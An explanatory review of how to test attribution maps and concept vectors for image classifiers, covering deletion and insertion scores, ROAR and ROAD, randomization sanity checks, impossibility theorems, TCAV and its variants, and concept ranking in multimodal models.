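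Schinagl and colleagues report deletion and insertion scores for a ViT-B/16 classifier on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. Grad-CAM gets 0.286 and 0.498, Integrated Gradients 0.186 and 0.554, and the patch-removal method TIS 0.142 and 0.638. The scores depend only on how the map ranks the pixels. Multiplying half the values in an Integrated Gradients map by ten would leave both scores unchanged if the ranking stayed the same, although the sum of the attributions would no longer be meaningful.

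These tests intervene on the picture, which brings them closer to measuring reliance than overlap does. Their weak point is the material that replaces the pixels. Suppose a zebra photograph has four patches, and the classifier relies on the flank and the head and ignores the grass and the sky. It gives the intact picture a zebra probability of 0.90. Map A ranks the patches flank, head, grass, sky. Map B wrongly puts the grass first, followed by flank, head and sky. The probabilities after each replacement might be these:

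| Map and fill | 1 patch | 2 patches | 3 patches | 4 patches | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A, flat grey | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Map B, flat grey | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Map A, blurred copy | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Map B, blurred copy | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.41 |

Painting the grass grey halves the zebra probability, even though the classifier never used the grass. The hard edges of the grey rectangle might raise the logit for "van" or disturb the features around the rectangle, so the two maps get nearly the same score. Replacing the grass with a blurred copy of the patch hardly changes the probability, and the test then separates the maps clearly.

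Deletion tests share the off-distribution problem with masking methods. When the classifier's score drops, the tester cannot tell whether the image lost evidence or just became unlike the training data. Binder and colleagues therefore use blurred patches, which keep the colours but remove the texture. But if a classifier relied on the yellow of dry grass, a blurred patch would still be yellow, and the test would miss the reliance. Insertion tests have the same problem in their early steps, when the input is a few scattered pixels on an empty canvas. Schinagl and colleagues average their scores over black, grey and blurred fills, which makes the result less dependent on one choice but does not make any of the fills realistic.

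The insertion and deletion curves can disagree. In segmentation experiments by Sakib and colleagues, insertion tended to favour broad maps, and a variant of Grad-CAM scored highest, whereas deletion favoured a method that masks regions one at a time. They decided not to rank methods by insertion alone. Overlap and removal metrics also disagreed in ImageNet results for a method called FAME.

### Retraining after removal

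If a network has never seen images with missing pixels, one solution is to train on them. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker and colleagues, 2018) proposed a test that does this, called ROAR (remove and retrain). The tester computes a map for every image in the dataset, replaces the top-ranked pixels, say 30% of them, with a constant, and trains a new network on the altered images. The tester repeats this for other percentages, with five training runs for each method and percentage because training varies from run to run. If accuracy falls even though the new network was trained on images with missing pixels, the removed pixels must have carried information about the class.

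The result is harder to interpret when accuracy holds up. The removed pixels may have been useless, or other pixels may carry the same information. If a zebra's legs are as striped as its flank, removing the flank barely lowers the new network's accuracy. ROAR may then show no drop until all the redundant evidence is gone.

A more serious problem is that ROAR tests a different network from the one the map explains. Suppose a faithful map of the horse classifier marks the copyright tag. The tester removes the tags, and the new network learns to recognise horses by their shape. Accuracy stays high, so the map scores poorly even though it was correct. ROAR measures how informative the highlighted pixels are in the dataset. This shows what the original network used only if that network used the most informative pixels. The shape of the holes can also reveal the class, for example if they outline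 a zebra.

Training so many networks takes a lot of computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) trained 120 networks to compare eight attribution methods at five percentages, with three runs each. It used the small CIFAR-10 images because ImageNet would have required too much computation. Integrated Gradients did poorly in this comparison despite its mathematical guarantees. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), also on CIFAR-10, found that accuracy did not drop for Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation until 70% of the pixels were removed.

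Some of this may have more to do with the maps' texture than with their faithfulness. In the same experiments, Grad-CAM did slightly better than the paper's own method, InputIBA, and smoothing the InputIBA maps closed the gap. Smoothing uses only the finished map, so it cannot add information about the network. It probably helps because the test then removes whole areas of the image, whereas a network can often guess scattered missing pixels from their neighbours. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds a persistent bias towards blurry maps in both ROAR and ROAD.

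ROAD (remove and debias) is meant to reproduce ROAR's results without retraining. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) fills each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the removal much less conspicuous. It ranked eight attribution methods with and without retraining, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were removed first. This is good evidence that retraining adds little once the fill is inconspicuous. Skipping retraining makes ROAD practical for large networks and means that it tests the network the map is supposed to explain, whereas ROAR tests a retrained one.

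### Small changes to the image

Robustness tests ask whether two nearly identical pictures get nearly identical maps. As Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, recount, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed a measure of this kind and found that nearby inputs can receive very different explanations. Measures of this type look for the largest value of

‖M(x) − M(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

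where M is the map and x′ ranges over images close to x. Ghorbani and colleagues went further and altered images imperceptibly, in ways that left the predicted label unchanged but drastically changed the map.

Stability is a poor measure of faithfulness, although an unstable map is of little practical use. A method that returned the same grey square for every photograph would be perfectly stable. A faithful map should also change when a slight change to the picture alters the evidence the network uses. Sakib and colleagues measured robustness as the average correlation between maps before and after adding noise, changing brightness or contrast, blurring or flipping the image. The region-masking method that did best on deletion was the least stable, and a gradient method related to HiResCAM was the most stable.

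*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) shows that adding a constant to every input can change the maps from many attribution methods, even when it has no effect on the model's predictions and so should not matter. For example, a network with one input that computes 2x has an output of 2 at x = 1. If we add 3 to the input and subtract 6 from the output to compensate, the new network computes 2x − 6. At x = 4, its output and gradient are both still 2, but gradient times input has changed from 1 × 2 = 2 to 4 × 2 = 8.

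Kindermans and colleagues propose input invariance as a requirement: a map should respond to a transformation of the input only as much as the model does. The plain gradient meets this requirement in this example, but whether Integrated Gradients does depends on the baseline. With a baseline of 0 in both networks, the attribution goes from 2 to 8, but if the baseline moves to 3 along with the data, it stays at 2. An input of 0 represents a different picture in each network, so keeping the baseline at 0 changes the reference picture. This failure affects anyone who leaves the baseline at a software default. For Integrated Gradients, though, it is another form of the baseline problem and has the same remedy, which is to choose a reference picture and use the input values that represent it in each network.

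### Randomizing the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tests attribution methods by altering the network instead of the image. If a method gives nearly the same map for a trained network and for one with random weights, the map cannot explain anything the network learned.

In the main version of the test, they replaced the weights of the top layer with random numbers, then those of the next layer down, and so on until no learned weights remained. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They also randomized single layers while leaving the rest intact, and repeated the tests on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. At each step they compared the new map with the original, using rank correlation with and without the signs of the attributions, and two measures of visual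 similarity.

A companion test used a network trained on randomly shuffled image labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network did no better than chance on new images. If a map looks the same for this network as for one trained on the correct labels, the map does not depend on any real relation between images and classes.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed in both tests and passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because they hardly changed however much of the network was randomized. This fits the earlier finding that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs its input. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, and the rank correlation of absolute values stayed high, but the rank correlation of signed values dropped to zero almost as soon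 as the top layers were randomized. The outline remained because both methods multiply by the input, which keeps the photograph visible whatever the gradients are.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which involves no trained model. The guided backpropagation maps looked strikingly similar to it. Convolution itself may be part of the reason. They showed that in a network with a single convolutional filter, a pixel's gradient depends only on which nearby ReLUs are active. That pattern is constant across a plain surface and changes at an edge, so edges appear in the map even if the filter is random.

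### Disputes over the randomization test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, accept that a map should depend on the model but argue that the choice of task distorted the results. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a trained network should respond to it, and a random network will too. Even a good method would therefore produce similar maps for the two networks. ImageNet photographs, which often show one centred object, may have the same effect.

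One way to test an attribution method is to use tasks in which a trained network must rely on different parts of the image than an untrained one. In one such task, a network saw a digit together with a rectangle or a circle and had to identify either the digit or the shape. In another, two small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, appeared side by side, and the label always came from a fixed group of five classes that included espresso. Guided backpropagation passed both tests. Its maps for trained networks marked the object that determined the label, while its maps for untrained networks marked both objects.

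This shows that guided backpropagation maps can depend on the network. However, the evidence is largely example maps, and the network for the picture pairs was only about 0.77 accurate. The result also doesn't resolve an older complaint, that guided backpropagation gave nearly identical maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" in a single network, because Yona and Greenfeld compared different networks. A network trained to ignore baboons may lose its response to them in the layers that guided backpropagation passes through, but a classifier that has to recognise both cats and dogs must keep its response to both. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the sanity check may be too weak to separate methods, since both methods they tried pass it on suitable tasks.

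Binder and colleagues examine why two tests of attribution methods disagree. Guided backpropagation and several variants of LRP do badly on the randomization test, but they beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients on a test that blurs the 30 highest-scoring regions of an image and measures how much the prediction falls. Binder and colleagues trace the disagreement to two properties of the randomization test.

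One is that noise gets an excellent score. A popular similarity measure, SSIM, contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

for each patch, where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two unrelated noise patterns have a covariance of zero, so the factor is close to zero and the test registers a large change. A method that ignored the network and returned fresh noise each time would come out near the top. Plain gradients resemble noise in deep networks, so their good result cannot be credited entirely to sensitivity to the weights.

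The other property is that randomizing from the top leaves much of the network unchanged. If the lower layers do not respond to a calm lake surface, the layers above them cannot respond to it either, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark before and after randomization. In a ResNet, connections that skip a layer carry the signal past the randomized weights, and Binder and colleagues found that the logits before and after randomizing a layer were still clearly correlated. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose the activations in one group are at least ten times as large as those in another group with the same number of activations. Binder and colleagues' theorem implies that, under random weights, the probability that the small activations outweigh a positive contribution from the large ones is at most about 3%.

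So a faithful map should keep some of its appearance after randomization, and a method whose map changes more is not necessarily better. Binder and colleagues recommend using the check only to test whether randomization affects the map at all, never to rank methods that pass. This seems right, and the same caution applies to positive results. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) runs the cascading test on a new transformer and takes the low similarity as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. But low similarity supports only the much weaker claim that the map depends on the weights.

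The occlusion results of Binder and colleagues also deserve some caution. Blurring barely changes a patch of clear sky but greatly changes a patch full of edges, so this version of the test may favour any map that follows edges. Scoring an edge detector's output with the same test would be a useful control. Binder and colleagues say that occlusion is not a perfect criterion, because it relies on partly implausible images and the measurements depend on how a region is altered.

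### What an attribution's value can guarantee

The tests so far compare methods by experiment, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit that applies to a whole family of them. The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the output would respond if one feature changed within a certain range, for example whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the zebra logit.

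The theorem has three conditions. First, the attribution method must satisfy completeness, the adding-up property introduced with Integrated Gradients. It must also be linear, meaning that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution of its own function. Integrated Gradients meets both requirements, as does SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's effect over different combinations of the other features. Second, the baseline must include values outside the range the user is asking about. A black baseline satisfies this for any pixel that isn't already nearly black. Third, the model must come from a class rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with piecewise linear behaviour outside it, which large ReLU networks can do.

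Under these conditions, no rule for reading the attributions can be relied on to beat guessing. If the user tries to tell two kinds of behaviour apart, then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where the two terms are the worst-case rates of correctly recognising each kind. Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for both and already reaches the limit.

An example with one input, x, and a baseline of 0 shows why. One function rises steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and keeps rising. Another rises from 0 to 1.5 at x = 0.5, then falls, passing through 1 at x = 1. Integrated Gradients gives x = 1 an attribution of 1 in both cases, because that is the difference between the output there and the output at the baseline. Yet increasing x slightly raises the first output and lowers the second. The attribution measures the total change from the baseline, so its sign doesn't tell us whether a small increase in x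 would raise or lower the output. A function that rises from 0 and is falling back through 0 at x = 1 would get an attribution of zero, even though its output is sensitive to x there.

The theorem therefore means that we cannot assume, as is common, that raising a feature with a positive attribution raises the output, or that a feature with zero attribution has no effect. The theorem concerns the worst case over all the models in the class, so these readings may still hold for some models. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove an average-case result for functions of the form axⁿ − x with a random coefficient a. The sign of the attribution disagrees with the direction of the local effect in at least a quarter of these cases.

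Most attribution methods still identify a linear model correctly, and the plain gradient reliably describes the effect of very small changes to the input. Integrated Gradients still divides up the difference between the model's output for the image and its output for the baseline. Users can also always test the network directly, without an attribution method. To find out whether an X-ray classifier depends on a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues propose altering the watermark's pixels many times and recording the output.

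They also tested whether real networks behave better than the worst case. For each dataset they trained ten networks, took 20 test examples and varied single features by up to 10% of their range. On image data they sampled ten pixels per image, and Integrated Gradients, SHAP, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME were all close to random guessing. The theorem does not cover the plain gradient, so its poor result must have another cause, perhaps the sharp fluctuations that SmoothGrad was meant to average out. In practice people seldom ask about single pixels, and this experiment gives little evidence about how well a map identifies an animal's whole flank, although the theorem does extend to groups of features.

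*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows a related impossibility result, that ordinary attributions fail even for very simple functions if a single group of features is correlated, as neighbouring pixels nearly always are. It proposes scoring groups of features instead of individual ones.

### Methods optimised for their own tests

By 2026, deletion and insertion had become the usual way to support a claim of faithfulness. In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat the deletion and insertion curves as the working test of whether a map is faithful. Applied researchers use these tests too. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition*, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) check a small network's Grad-CAM maps with deletion, insertion and weight randomization before concluding that the network follows the signing hand. Researchers also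 use removal tests on automatically discovered concepts.

Several new methods optimise the quantities that these tests measure. Gu and colleagues divide an image into 64 regions and search for a set that keeps the class probability high when everything else is hidden. That probability is the height of the insertion curve once those regions have been inserted, and they report the best results on insertion and deletion. Trying many sets and measuring the result is a direct way to find which regions are enough to keep the prediction, given a certain fill. But their insertion and deletion scores are no more independent as evidence of faithfulness than those of the explainer that Schinagl and colleagues trained on the same tests.

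Searching hard also worsens the off-distribution problem, because the search may find odd-looking images that happen to score highly. Schinagl and colleagues warn that training their explainer on individual pixels could lead it to exploit weaknesses of the classifier, so they rank larger regions on a grid whose size and position vary at random.

Their explainer's results depend heavily on the optimisation. On ViT-B/16, a single pass scores 0.611 on insertion, below the 0.638 of TIS. The score rises to 0.649 only after three further steps that optimise insertion and deletion on the test image itself. On the related ViT-B/32, the explainer stays slightly behind TIS on insertion even after these steps, although it leads clearly on deletion. Another method, MDA, optimises the metrics separately for every image and does fairly well on both. But when the testers multiply the image by MDA's map,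 which darkens low-scoring areas, the class probability falls by 49% on average, against 11% for TIS. Schinagl and colleagues say that tests with ROAD and with object outlines confirm their method's advantage, but ROAD is closely related to deletion, and object outlines mainly measure plausibility. A task like the espresso and baboon pairs, where the builder knows which picture decides the label, would be a more independent check.

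Jiao and colleagues search for the image regions that support a classifier's prediction, then retrain the classifier to use the corresponding regions when the image is flipped or rotated. On ImageNet-100 with ViT-B/16, the insertion score improved by 52.1% and the deletion score by 62.2%, while accuracy fell by 0.28 percentage points. Large improvements on those two metrics were expected, because the search had already scored regions by how well they preserve the prediction and how much it drops without them. Accuracy on transformed images is a fairer test, since the search did not score regions by it. On the full ImageNet, this accuracy rose by 0.55 percentage points for one network and 0.33 for another.

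## How does a concept vector measure a classifier's sensitivity to a concept?

Even a faithful attribution map shows only where the evidence is. To test whether a classifier responds to stripes, an analyst first has to find how a layer's activations represent them. Linear probes and Network Dissection are both ways to find a property in the activations. TCAV, from Kim and colleagues, also uses the gradient of the logit.

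### Linear probes

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained a separate linear classifier on the activations of each layer. The probe for one layer computes

softmax(Wh + b)

where h is the list of activations, W and b are the probe's own weights, and the softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Alain and Bengio compare the probes to thermometers that measure the temperature in many places at once.

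The probes learned to predict ImageNet classes, though any labelled property would do. For ResNet-50, a probe on the raw pixels was wrong for 99% of images. Probes at the ends of the network's four stages had error rates of 88%, 76%, 51% and 31%. The error rose only once between consecutive blocks, by one percentage point.

Later layers contain no more information about the image than earlier ones, because each layer computes its activations from earlier layers and can lose information but not add any. The pixels of a zebra photograph contain all the information the network has about the stripes, but a weighted sum of pixels cannot detect them, because the same pixel may be black in one zebra photograph and white in another. The network gradually transforms this information into a form that a linear classifier can use, and a linear probe measures how far the transformation has progressed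 at a given layer.

High probe accuracy doesn't prove that the network learned the property. In a small network for classifying handwritten digits, the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers while the network still had random weights. Comparing the results with those from an untrained copy shows how much of the accuracy is due to training. A probe with too many weights can also fit noise. Some early layers of Inception v3 have a few million activations, so Alain and Bengio gave each probe a random 1,000 of its layer's activations.

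### Concepts in single units

A concept might also have its own unit. In a convolutional layer, a unit is one channel, which has a single feature map. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) compared the feature maps of individual units with labels from the Broden dataset. These labels mark the pixels that show a given colour, material, part or object, while labels for textures and scenes apply to the whole image.

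For each unit, they find the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions in the dataset. They enlarge the feature map to the size of the image and keep the region above that level. The unit's score for a concept is the intersection over union of this region and the labelled pixels, calculated over the whole dataset:

IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

M is the unit's region in an image, and L is the region labelled with the concept. Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector if its score exceeds 0.04. This threshold is lenient, but they found that other thresholds ranked the networks in the same order.

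Colour and texture detectors dominated the early layers of AlexNet, an older convolutional network, while more object and part detectors appeared in the last convolutional layer. Human raters accepted 71% of the method's labels for interpretable units in the last convolutional layer and 37% in the first.

Bau and colleagues also tested whether single units match concepts better than random directions in activation space do. They replaced the 256 units of one AlexNet layer with random mixtures of them, using a rotation that the next layer could undo so that the network's outputs would stay the same. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, so single units do match concepts more often than random directions do. But the experiment shows that a network can work equally well with its concepts spread over many units, where a search for single-unit detectors would miss them.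 A linear probe is less likely to miss them because it can give each unit its own weight.

### From example images to a vector

TCAV uses a linear classifier for this reason. The analyst collects images that show the concept, say striped fabrics, and a set of random images. The network processes both sets, and the analyst records the activations at one layer as a list for each image. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two groups of lists by computing

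w · a + b

where a holds the activations, w holds one weight per activation, and b is a constant. A positive result means "striped". The points where the result is zero form a flat boundary in activation space, and w is perpendicular to it. Scaled to a length of one and pointing towards the striped images, this vector is the CAV, written v.

Kim and colleagues measured the linear classifiers' accuracy on new images and found that colours could be decoded throughout the network, while accuracy for objects and people rose in later layers.

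They also checked what their vectors had captured by ranking other pictures by similarity to a CAV. When they ranked pictures of stripes by a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes. The vector had evidently captured some aspect of the clothes in the example photographs, which an analyst going only by the label "CEO" might not expect.

### The directional derivative and the TCAV score

To bring in the classifier's output, Kim and colleagues calculate how the logit changes when the activations move a tiny distance ε along the CAV. For image x, class k and layer l,

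S(x) = lim [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v, as ε goes to 0

Here f(x) stands for the activations at layer l, and h is the rest of the network, which maps those activations to the logit of class k. This directional derivative is the image's sensitivity to the concept. It equals the logit's derivative with respect to each activation, multiplied by the matching entry of the CAV and summed over all activations.

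As a formula, the TCAV score is

TCAV = (number of images in the class with S(x) > 0) / (number of images in the class)

Suppose a layer has only two activations and the CAV for stripes is (0.6, 0.8). Five zebra photographs might give these results:

| Zebra photograph | Gradient of the zebra logit | Sensitivity | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 | yes |
| 2 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2 | no |
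| 3 | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.2 | yes |
| 4 | (0.01, 0) | 0.006 + 0 = 0.006 | yes |
| 5 | (−0.5, 1) | −0.3 + 0.8 = 0.5 | yes |

Four of the five sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. The fourth photograph counts as much as the first, although its logit barely responds to the concept. If all the gradients were a thousand times smaller, the score would still be 0.8. A TCAV score therefore measures how consistently the concept raises the logit across a class, and it can be high even when the effect is negligible. Kim and colleagues note that one could instead use the size of the sensitivities, which average about 0.3 in this example.

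If a layer feeds into an average and then a linear final layer, as the last convolutional layer of GoogLeNet does, the gradient of the logit at that layer is the same for every image. All the images then have the same sensitivity, so a single CAV can only give a score of 0 or 1. An intermediate score from such a layer must come from averaging over several CAVs, so it reflects disagreement between the vectors, not differences between the images.

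### The significance test

A linear classifier will return a vector even if the "concept" is a random pile of photographs, and that vector will have a TCAV score too. Kim and colleagues therefore train the CAV many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random images each time. A meaningful concept should give similar scores across the runs. A t-test then compares the mean score m with 0.5, the value expected if the concept had no consistent effect:

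t = (m − 0.5) / (s / √n)

where s is the standard deviation of the scores and n is the number of runs. Kim and colleagues discard the concept if the difference is not significant, after a correction for making two comparisons. In one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high score for zebras, and the test eliminated it.

With this many runs, the test can detect very small differences. If the scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1, 500 runs give a t of about 4.5, which is highly significant, though 0.52 is hardly different from the 0.5 that indicates no effect. The test varies only the random images, so if the striped examples are unrepresentative, for instance because they all show fabrics, every run shares the problem and the scores can still agree.

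### Relative CAVs and what TCAV found

A classifier trained to separate striped images from random ones may detect any regular pattern, in which case its vector would also respond to dots. To isolate stripes, the analyst can train the classifier on striped images against dotted and meshed ones. Kim and colleagues call the resulting vector a relative CAV. With just two concepts, the vector for stripes against dots is the reverse of the vector for dots against stripes, so a positive sensitivity to one is a negative sensitivity to the other. A high relative score for stripes therefore shows that the logit is higher for stripes than for dots, but dots might still raise it compared with a plain surface.

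Kim and colleagues used relative CAVs to examine GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two widely used ImageNet classifiers. Stripes mattered for predicting zebras, red for fire engines, and the Siberian husky for dogsleds. For dumbbells, the concept "arms" scored higher than the alternatives, even though each concept had only 30 example pictures. This agrees with an earlier finding that images generated to show how a network represents a dumbbell included an arm holding it.

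Other results pointed to bias. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and a racial category was relevant to "ping-pong ball", though nobody had trained the networks to recognise gender or race. The race concept had a stronger effect near the output, while stripes already affected the zebra logit in earlier layers. The gender and race scores measure how the logit responds to vectors that Kim and colleagues made from photographs of people, and these vectors may also capture other differences between the photographs, such as clothing or setting.

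Kim and colleagues also applied TCAV to a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from level 0 to level 4 in photographs of the retina. For level 4, the signs that doctors use had high scores and an unrelated sign had a low one. For level 1, a type of aneurysm had a fairly high score, although doctors associate it with more severe disease. The model often graded level 1 cases as level 2, which fits this result. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give the aneurysms less weight at level 1. The weight given to aneurysms plausibly explains the error, but confirming this would require removing them from some images and seeing whether the grade changed.

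### Classifier weights or a difference of means

The weights that best separate two groups of images may not point in the direction in which the concept changes the activations. Suppose that stripes add 1 to a layer's first activation and leave the second alone, while brightness adds the same large, varying amount to both. The concept direction is (1, 0). But a linear classifier trained to detect stripes learns to subtract the second activation from the first, because using the first alone would confuse stripes with brightness. Its weights are therefore close to (1, −1).

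This can reverse a TCAV result. If the gradient of the logit is (0.5, 1), the sensitivity is 0.5 along (1, 0) and about −0.35 along (1, −1) scaled to unit length. Adding stripes would raise the logit, but TCAV would count this image as evidence that stripes lower it.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, call classifier weights a filter and unrelated influences such as brightness distractors. Filters also depend on the scale of the activations, because an activation with larger values needs a smaller weight. Their alternative, the pattern CAV, reverses the regression. Instead of predicting the concept from the activations, it predicts each activation from whether the concept is present. For a concept that is either present or absent, this simplifies to a difference of means:

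v ∝ mean activations with the concept − mean activations without it

The symbol ∝ means that only the direction matters. In the brightness example, the two groups are equally bright on average, so brightness cancels out and the result is (1, 0).

To compare the two kinds of vector against a known true direction, Pahde and colleagues made matching images with and without each concept. They added timestamps to pictures of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of hands, and changed the body parts of computer-generated birds. In all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network, pattern CAVs were closer to the true direction than filters from a support vector machine (SVM), a common linear classifier. The filters separated the two groups of images better, so an analyst who chose the most accurate classifier would have chosen the worse direction. These experiments suit a difference of means because the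 researchers inserted the concepts themselves. If an analyst's striped photographs are also brighter than the random ones, a pattern CAV will point partly towards brightness.

Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, arrived at nearly the same calculation while looking for speed. The last-layer activations of a recent vision transformer can number over a million, and a study may need CAVs for hundreds of concepts, each repeated many times. FastCAV skips the classifier and subtracts the mean of all the images from the mean of the concept images:

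v ∝ mean of concept images − mean of concept and random images together

The overall mean lies on the line between the two group means, so this vector points in the same direction as a pattern CAV computed from the same images. Schmalwasser and colleagues report that FastCAV was on average 46 times and up to 64 times faster than an SVM, with similar accuracy and more stable vectors.

They also give conditions under which FastCAV and an SVM find the same direction. The activations of both groups must follow normal distributions that spread equally in every direction, and the layer must have so many activations that nearly all the images help determine the SVM's boundary. The brightness example violates the equal-spread condition, because the activations vary far more along (1, 1) than across it. This explains how Schmalwasser and colleagues can recommend the difference of means because it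 agrees with the SVM, while Pahde and colleagues recommend it because it differs from the SVM. Which reason holds for a given layer depends on how strong the distractors are in that layer.

The choice of direction also affects attempts to repair a classifier. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes a family of methods that use a CAV to represent a shortcut. P-ClArC removes the component along the CAV from each image's activations, while RR-ClArC penalises the network for being sensitive to that direction. If the CAV points partly towards something other than the shortcut, these repairs will suppress that as well.

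### α-TCAV

Any CAV depends on which images the analyst collected, so *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) treats the CAV as a random vector. The variance of a CAV is roughly inversely proportional to the number of images, but the TCAV score does not always stabilize as images are added. If the logit is insensitive to a concept, the estimated sensitivity fluctuates around zero. More images make the fluctuations smaller, but the sign remains random, and the TCAV score uses only the sign.

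Averaging over many CAVs reduces this instability. But Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, point out that it is wasteful when the number of images is limited. Splitting 1,000 images into five batches of 200 gives five noisier vectors, and the noise pulls the average score towards 0.5. They recommend estimating one CAV from all the images and replacing the yes-or-no count with a smooth one:

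α-TCAV = average of Φ(κ S(x) / τ(x)) over the images of the class

Here τ(x) is the standard error of the image's sensitivity, which comes from uncertainty in the CAV. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero, and the constant κ sets how sharply it rises. With κ = 1, normally distributed errors and no prior expectation about the sign, each image contributes the probability that its true sensitivity is positive. A very large κ gives the ordinary TCAV score. Schnoor and colleagues also derive a smaller κ that gives the same expected score as averaging over batches, with no more variance.

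In the example with five zebras, suppose the standard error is 0.1 for every image. The contributions are then 1.00, 0.02, 0.98, 0.52 and 1.00, and the score drops from 0.80 to 0.70. The photograph with a sensitivity of 0.006 now counts for about half, which is reasonable because its sign is uncertain. But if the analyst collected enough images to reduce the standard error to 0.001, the same photograph would count for almost 1 again. With κ = 1, α-TCAV therefore corrects for uncertainty about the sign of an effect but does not measure whether the effect is large enough to matter.

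Schnoor and colleagues tested their scores on a ResNet-18 network and photographs of birds, with ten attributes, ten species and 250 new CAVs for each setting. Ordinary TCAV was consistently the most variable method. The ranking of the concepts hardly changed, so their scores help mainly in borderline cases. Comparing all birds with an attribute to all birds without it gave considerably different results from comparing them within each species and averaging. The first comparison also picks up differences between species, and smoothing the score cannot remove these from the vector.

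### Large multimodal models

Large multimodal models take images and text as input and produce text, so they have no logit for a class such as zebra. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) replace the logit with the log-probability of a chosen answer. For example, they show the model a skin lesion, ask whether it is benign or malignant, and divide the log-probability of "malignant" by the number of tokens in the word.

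They also avoid collecting example images for each concept. A separate model, which places images and words in a shared space, scores how well each image matches each of about 20,000 common English words plus a list of medical terms. For every word, a regression then predicts these scores from the activations of the model under study, and the regression weights, scaled to a length of one, serve as the CAV. The importance of word k is the average sensitivity over N images:

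ψₖ = (1/N) Σ ∇S(aᵢ) · vₖ

S is the log-probability of the answer and aᵢ holds the activations for image i. Unlike a TCAV score, this average reflects the size of each effect. Janizek and colleagues repeat the procedure on random resamples of the images and test whether the average differs from zero. Because they test many words, they divide the usual 0.05 threshold by the number of words, which gives 0.0000025 for 20,000 words. The regression weights are still a filter, so the distractor problem that Pahde and colleagues describe also applies here.

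To check the method, Janizek and colleagues trained models on simple drawings in which they controlled how strongly features such as colour and shape predicted the label. They compared the importance scores with the measured effect of changing each feature. The correlation was 0.53 overall and above 0.6 for six of the eight pairs of features. The method failed for left versus right and top versus bottom, which are properties that an attribution map shows well. Two of the six successes relied on unexpected words, such as "loops" for empty shapes and "spots" for filled ones. An auditor who did not know the right answer could not have used it to choose such words.

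A harder test showed an advantage of using the model's gradients. In this test, a feature counted against the label during training but appeared alongside it in the audit images. The gradient-based method correctly identified whether the feature counted for or against the label in 92% of cases. A method that only correlated image features with the model's answers was correct in 18%, because it followed the pattern in the audit images.

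With photographs of skin lesions, "tattoo" and "purpura" (purple spots caused by bleeding under the skin) were among the words that raised the probability of "malignant". The images that best matched the vectors for these words showed the blue and purple ink that dermatologists use to mark lesions for biopsy. An auditor who hadn't looked at these images would have drawn the wrong conclusion from the word "tattoo". Similarly, the vector for "hair" responded to scalps, and in chest X-rays the vector for "wiring" responded to pacemaker wires and other medical devices. The scores for the skin photographs suggested that one model responded to ink on dark skin with or without worked examples in its prompt, but to ink on light skin only without them. When Janizek and colleagues drew blue and purple dots on generated pictures of skin, the model's answers changed as predicted.

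## Does a high concept score show that the model relies on the concept?

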